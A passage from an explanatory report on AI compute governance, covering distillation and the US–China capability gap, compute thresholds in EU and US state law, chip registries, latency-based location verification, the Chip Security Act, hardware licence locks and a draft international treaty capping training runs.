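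Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, gets around that secrecy and lets a developer benefit from computation that the other model's developer paid for. DeepSeek demonstrated how well it works in its paper on R1 by training the same 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and 73% when it learned from R1's written solutions instead.

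In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even at 5,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total about 80 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text Meituan used for LongCat. Distillation on that scale can't replace pre-training, but it could save a lot of expensive post-training.

If Chinese models depend heavily on distillation from American ones, they should do worst where American models refuse to answer. That is one possible explanation for Kimi K3's cyber results, and The Decoder also suggests it. Moonshot may instead have done less training on cyberattacks.

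Public benchmarks may also hide part of the gap, because developers can train for them more easily than for private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four-month gap nearly eight months. The correction doesn't apply in the same way to the AISI results, since the institute uses its own tasks. Private tests can also overstate the gap if the company hosting an open model runs it badly.

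A lag of eight months would fit the 28% example almost exactly, but this match shouldn't be taken too seriously, since both numbers are uncertain. Individual models fit the formula less well:

| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
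| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, less than six months later and with about an eleventh of the computation. Even if better methods cut the computation needed sixteenfold a year, an elevenfold reduction should have taken about ten months. Distillation, unusually good methods or errors in the estimates may explain the faster progress. Epoch AI marks the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

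Training Grok 4 took over seven times as much computation as training GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Two American companies with plenty of chips therefore differed in efficiency by more than a year's progress at the middle rate. Scale helps a developer, but the size of its final training run doesn't reliably predict how its model will rank.

### Shortages at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent

On one interpretation of this evidence, the American limits have failed. Chinese developers have kept within several months of the frontier and charge much less. AISI estimated that its simulated network attack cost $85 a run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. DeepSeek now serves users on Ascend chips and says this has worked in production, as Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Cunningham concludes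 that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models and clusters, rather than whether they can build them.

The other interpretation is that the limits hold back experiments and service to customers, which benchmark scores don't measure. Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted the length of documents its chatbot will read because it was moving chips to training, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Hindustan Times version of that report adds that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3, and apologised in October for limiting usage again. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

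Larger companies expect trouble too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new American rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Switching to Huawei's chips won't help them soon, because some recent orders for the Ascend 950DT won't arrive until the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

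Shortages alone don't prove that export controls are responsible, because Anthropic and Microsoft have also reported them. But when Anthropic ran short, it could rent several hundred thousand GPUs from SpaceX. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, earned $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI. Chips explain only part of this gap, since customers can run Z.ai's open models without paying it. But a developer that has to turn subscribers away also has less money for its next model.

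The second interpretation fits the evidence better. Chinese developers had enough chips for a competitive final training run, especially while they could rent more abroad, but not enough to run many experiments and serve everyone who wanted their models.

The November rule will test this. If Chinese developers lost the 30% of their computing power that they rent, and cut their training runs in proportion, the formula predicts an extra lag of

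ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.2 years

or about two and a half months. That is smaller than the disagreement between existing measures of the lag, so benchmarks might not reveal it. Longer waits for new models and tighter usage limits would probably appear first.

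## Proposals to register, locate or cap AI chips

Export controls apply when a company sells a chip abroad. Afterwards, the US government often doesn't know where the chip is or what it computes, which has let Chinese companies obtain smuggled chips and rent others overseas. Other proposals would track chips, or the computation done on them, after the sale. The mildest would only require developers to report very large training runs, and the strongest would ban such runs everywhere.

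### Legal duties above a threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents.

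California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their safety rules. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

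None of these laws limits the size of a training run. They also leave officials little time to react, because large clusters reach the thresholds quickly. At 35% utilisation and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100, the time to 10²⁶ is

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

| Threshold | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 days | 8 hours |
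| California and New York, 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 days | 3.3 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. A developer with a million H100s could finish the run before officials had time to read the notification. The European deadline runs from when the developer knows it will cross the threshold, so the Commission can get earlier notice of a planned run, but only if the developer is open about its plans.

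The thresholds are also only a rough guide to which models are most capable. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is above both thresholds and GPT-5 is above only the European one, though GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch's capability index. Kimi K2.5 is below both, though it scored almost as high as GPT-5. These estimates are so uncertain that only OpenAI can say for sure whether GPT-5 crossed 10²⁶. Regulators therefore need a way to check developers' own records.

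Better methods make a fixed threshold less useful over time. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability three- to sixfold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take only 10²⁵ after 15 to 25 months. Legislators should lower a threshold meant to cover any model that could help build a weapon, but raise one meant to cover only the leading models of the day, because the largest training runs keep growing. The European Commission can deal with part of this problem by changing its threshold or by designating a model below it as a systemic risk.

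Thresholds seem unlikely to entrench the largest companies. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million, so any company that can afford one can also afford to report on it. The risk of entrenchment is greater in Europe, where a run costing perhaps $10 million can bring a start-up under the rules. Developers can't avoid these laws by splitting a run across sites, because the laws count the total computation wherever it takes place.

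### Lists of chips and customers

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A chip registry would be more detailed. Sastry and colleagues include an international one among their policy options. In a typical design, each chip has a serial number, and its maker, sellers and owners report each time it changes hands. The bookkeeping would be manageable, since Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, a small fraction of the number of new cars governments register each year.

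Making people report honestly is harder. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually use a shell company, which imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A registry would list the shell company as the last owner. Inspections would help, but BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how companies can pass them by displaying non-functional replica servers after moving the real chips elsewhere.

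A registry of owners also does not show who rents the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and to report those who trained certain large models. It had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. The November 2026 rule on remote access brings back part of the idea, because the operator of a foreign data centre has to find out whether a customer has its headquarters in China to know whether it needs a licence.

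A customer could get around such checks by renting a few hundred chips from each of many providers under different names. That would be enough for inference and experiments. Using all the chips in one training run is harder, because synchronous training needs constant communication among them. Newer methods let each group of chips take a hundred or more training steps on its own before sharing its changes, which cuts communication several hundredfold.

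In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 112 H100s, in 14 groups of eight across three continents. By the usual formula, the run took

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Grok 4 took about 8,000 times as much. The experiment shows that scattered chips can train a small model together, but not that they could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost. Splitting an order is therefore a bigger problem for rules with low limits than for rules aimed at the largest training runs.

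Cloud providers could catch split orders by comparing their customer lists, but those lists reveal a lot about a developer's plans. Anthropic has warned investors about what its suppliers can learn from its orders. Sastry and colleagues count leaks of commercial information among the main risks of governing AI through chips, and recommend exempting small-scale computing. Providers could also report to a regulator only the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use, without recording what the chips computed.

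Larger clusters make registries easier to run. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's November database hold about 4.9 million H100 equivalents, equal to roughly a quarter of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. A government could cover a large share of the world's AI chips by starting with a few dozen sites.

### Timing a chip's reply

A registry records where a chip should be, but location verification can test whether it is there. GPS would not work well, because people can fake its signals, and the real ones often can't penetrate a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and return:

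1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. Modern Nvidia GPUs already have a way to prove their identity.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
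5. The server calculates the greatest distance that the message could have travelled in that time.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a company says that its chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is then at most

200,000 km/s × 0.008 s ÷ 2 = 800 km away

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal sent from Singapore through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replied within 8 milliseconds would have to be within 1,200 kilometres, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 kilometres per second.

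A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 25 milliseconds to answer could be 2,500 kilometres away or nearby on a congested network. A dishonest owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer. Honest owners therefore have a reason to answer quickly, and a regulator can treat slow or missing replies as grounds for an inspection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests combining timing checks with inspections in this way, but notes that the timing check gives limited information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

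IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version of the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would also expose the replica servers, because they have no key to sign with.

A smuggler could try to extract the key from a chip and put it in a computer near the landmark server. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, accepts that software alone is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that software tracking would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That is probably right if each chip has to be attacked separately, but a software flaw shared by all the chips could let one attack work on every one of them.

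Larger clusters make smuggling easier to detect by this method. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. A handful that stop replying may have broken, but 10,000 stopping at once would need an explanation.

Location checks can't stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Johor can train a model for a Chinese company without leaving its permitted location. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide more than twice as much computing power as smuggled ones. The checks will also miss many of the chips that smugglers have already delivered, because the owners have no reason to install the location-checking software.

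### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of position

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require a "chip security mechanism" on high-performance AI chips in two export-control classes before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A July 2025 draft on file with the House Rules Committee would accept several kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timed replies. Chipmakers might therefore be able to comply without electronic tracking. They would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

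In March 2026 the bill became eligible for a vote by the full House. Some lawmakers wanted to go more slowly. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have officials first assess the possible mechanisms and their costs. In early December Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act but was considering including it in the annual defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, the head of an advocacy group, who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass at up to 65%.

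Nvidia's public position changed a lot in 18 months. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

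Nvidia's products support Foster's account. By December 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with the company's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use its tool, Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the US Commerce Department will be able to audit the results.

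At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, in which the chips went astray at "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. If he is right about the supply chain, that is a good reason to track the chips themselves, since the first buyer's paperwork won't show where they ended up.

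Nvidia's new requirement is narrower than the bill. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 2% of the chips Nvidia will produce in 2026. Foreign cloud providers are a sensible place to start, because Megaspeed, the company under investigation for possible smuggling, is one of them. But the requirement doesn't bind AMD, and Nvidia could drop it once the scandal passes.

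Some opponents fear that tracking would become surveillance. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be back doors, which the company denies. Critics in the United States compare the idea with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government proposal to build a back door into encrypted devices. A signed reply reveals a chip's identity and rough location, far less than the Clipper Chip would have exposed. The objection is more serious for a provision in a later version of the bill. A technology trade group warns in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that this provision raises the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could show the government what customers compute.

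### Chips that refuse to run

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Reuters described an earlier version of his plan, which would have tracked chips and prevented unlicensed ones from starting up.

Such a licence could be a short digital file that a regulator signs for one chip and a limited period. When the chip starts, it checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, and it doesn't run without a valid licence. The regulator could stop the chip by declining to renew the licence, without needing to contact the chip.

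Sastry and colleagues discuss other ways to enforce limits through hardware. A chip could be designed to exchange data quickly with a small group of neighbours but only slowly with everything else. The group could run models for customers but would work poorly as part of a giant training run. Hardware could also require approval from several parties before a risky run, so that a company or government could not start one alone.

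Engineers have demonstrated signed identities and location checks on H100s. They have made much less progress on locks that could withstand a determined government. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security estimated that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, but that less secure ones could be ready in months. More than a year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they knew of no significant progress. They hope engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

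Nvidia's attempt to limit its gaming chips is a discouraging precedent. In 2021 the company restricted how fast some of them could mine cryptocurrency, so that miners would leave more for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one chip model, and by 2022 mining programs had defeated it completely. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have far more resources than the miners did. Permanent limits are more reliable, but a regulator can't adjust them later. For example, no licence can restore the arithmetic capacity missing from the H20.

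Locks would also create new risks. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to everyone, and a regulator could use its power to favour some developers over others. A large company with lawyers in Washington would probably find it easier to renew 100,000 licences than a new company would to get its first 1,000. Foreign buyers might choose Huawei chips over ones that the United States could disable.

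Larger clusters have mixed effects on this proposal. Someone evading the controls would have to unlock more chips for a frontier run, which helps the regulator unless one flaw unlocks them all. But mistakes also become more disruptive. If one chip in a million wrongly refused to run on any given day, a synchronous run on a million chips would fail about once a day for that reason alone.

### A worldwide cap

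Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions made under it. The table compares the treaty's main limits with models and sites from 2026 and earlier.

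| Limit in the draft | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs above | 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4 times as much, Grok 4 about 500 times |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ FLOP | INTELLECT-1's whole run took 0.6 times as much |
| Inspectors must approve runs above | 10²² FLOP | Chinchilla took about 60 times as much |
| Monitoring of clusters above | 16 H100 equivalents | One NVL72 rack holds 72 newer GPUs; Colossus 2 has 92,000 times the limit |

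The draft doesn't ban large clusters. Companies could keep using them to run existing models, provided inspectors could verify what the chips were doing. But a large cluster can break the training limit very quickly. At 35% utilisation, the times are roughly

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 21 days | 5.7 years |
| Huawei's Horinger site, 81,000 H100 equivalents | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
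| Colossus 2, 1,475,000 H100 equivalents | 19 seconds | 32 minutes |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which shortens the times for 16 H100s to about a week and two years. They chose a limit of 16 partly because that many H100s cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would exceed it.

### How inspectors would check

Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register of the chips and their connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

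Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A country that wanted to hide chips would therefore split them into small groups. The draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers and police powers to find these groups, which may not work if the government responsible for the search is itself hiding the chips.

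The draft lets inspectors use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to check what the chips at a known site are doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could also require slow cables in a data centre that is meant only to run existing models. For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run.

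Operators would also declare their computations, and inspectors could rerun samples to see whether they got the same results. At this stage, a larger cluster is harder to police. Suppose the operator of Colossus 2 secretly put 1% of its capacity into a banned run. That is almost 15,000 H100 equivalents, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 54 hours. If each random sample had a 1% chance of hitting the false part of the declaration, inspectors would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of catching it, since

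1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

They would have to check them all in little more than two days to stop the run in time. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run using 1% of the capacity would take 33 days to reach the limit, so they could spread the same number of samples over a month.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does comparable work at nuclear sites, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But a seal shows whether someone has moved material, so it would not detect a chip switching in place from a permitted computation to a forbidden one.

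### Hidden chips and better methods

Distributed training is a serious problem for the 16-chip limit. On the draft's assumptions, 24 groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month if they lost no efficiency, and the chips would cost about $12 million. INTELLECT-1 was trained on groups of chips half that size. The draft legally covers such groups by treating chips that work on the same job as a single cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the groups were working together.

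Splitting chips into hidden groups becomes less useful for larger runs. Repeating Grok 4's training run within a year would take about 16,000 H100s in 1,000 hidden groups, all linked. The draft can therefore probably prevent secret runs at today's frontier scale more reliably than it can enforce its own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better methods weaken that conclusion over time. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to less than one H100 after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues conclude that the agreement must also ban research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

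The ban on research is the draft's most intrusive demand, and it doesn't fit the usual case for governing AI through chips. That case relies on chips being large, expensive and countable, but a researcher can test some ideas on a small computer and take the results across a border in their head. Without the ban, though, the cap on training would slowly stop working. The cap is therefore more believable as a way to gain a few years than as a way to halt progress for decades.

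The draft also assumes that existing models can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025 but warned that monitoring would become much harder if that changed. By September 2026 Dario Amodei was writing that AI systems did much of the work of building their successors. If so, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked the permitted models to do, which would threaten users' privacy far more than counting training operations does. "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter from computer scientists, calls for work on tools of this kind, but nobody has shown that they would be reliable enough for two rival governments.

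Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this much control over computing, but argue that a race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument depends on their view that superintelligence is close, so a reader who doubts that view has much less reason to accept the monitoring.

The cap would also give today's leading developers some protection from new competitors. They could keep selling models they trained before the agreement, while a newcomer would need a special exemption to train a comparable one. But the leading developers couldn't build much better models either, and customers would probably pay less over time for models that never improved.

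### Chips left over from a halt

A halt in training might lead to a sudden jump in the scale of training afterwards if companies kept building clusters. The computing power of the largest AI site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued through a two-year halt, the first training run afterwards could use about 11 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Researchers would have missed the intermediate models, from which they might have learned what goes wrong as capability increases. To prevent this, the draft would let the United States and China limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. Companies would also have less reason to build if they couldn't train new models, though they would still need chips for inference.

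Production limits don't remove existing chips. If the United States left the agreement and took control of Colossus 2, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 11 days, assuming the site could work as one cluster. Other countries would have that long to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues admit that dismantling the chips and their factories would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they thought governments would be more likely to accept that. Every larger cluster that companies finish before an agreement makes this compromise riskier by giving other countries less warning.
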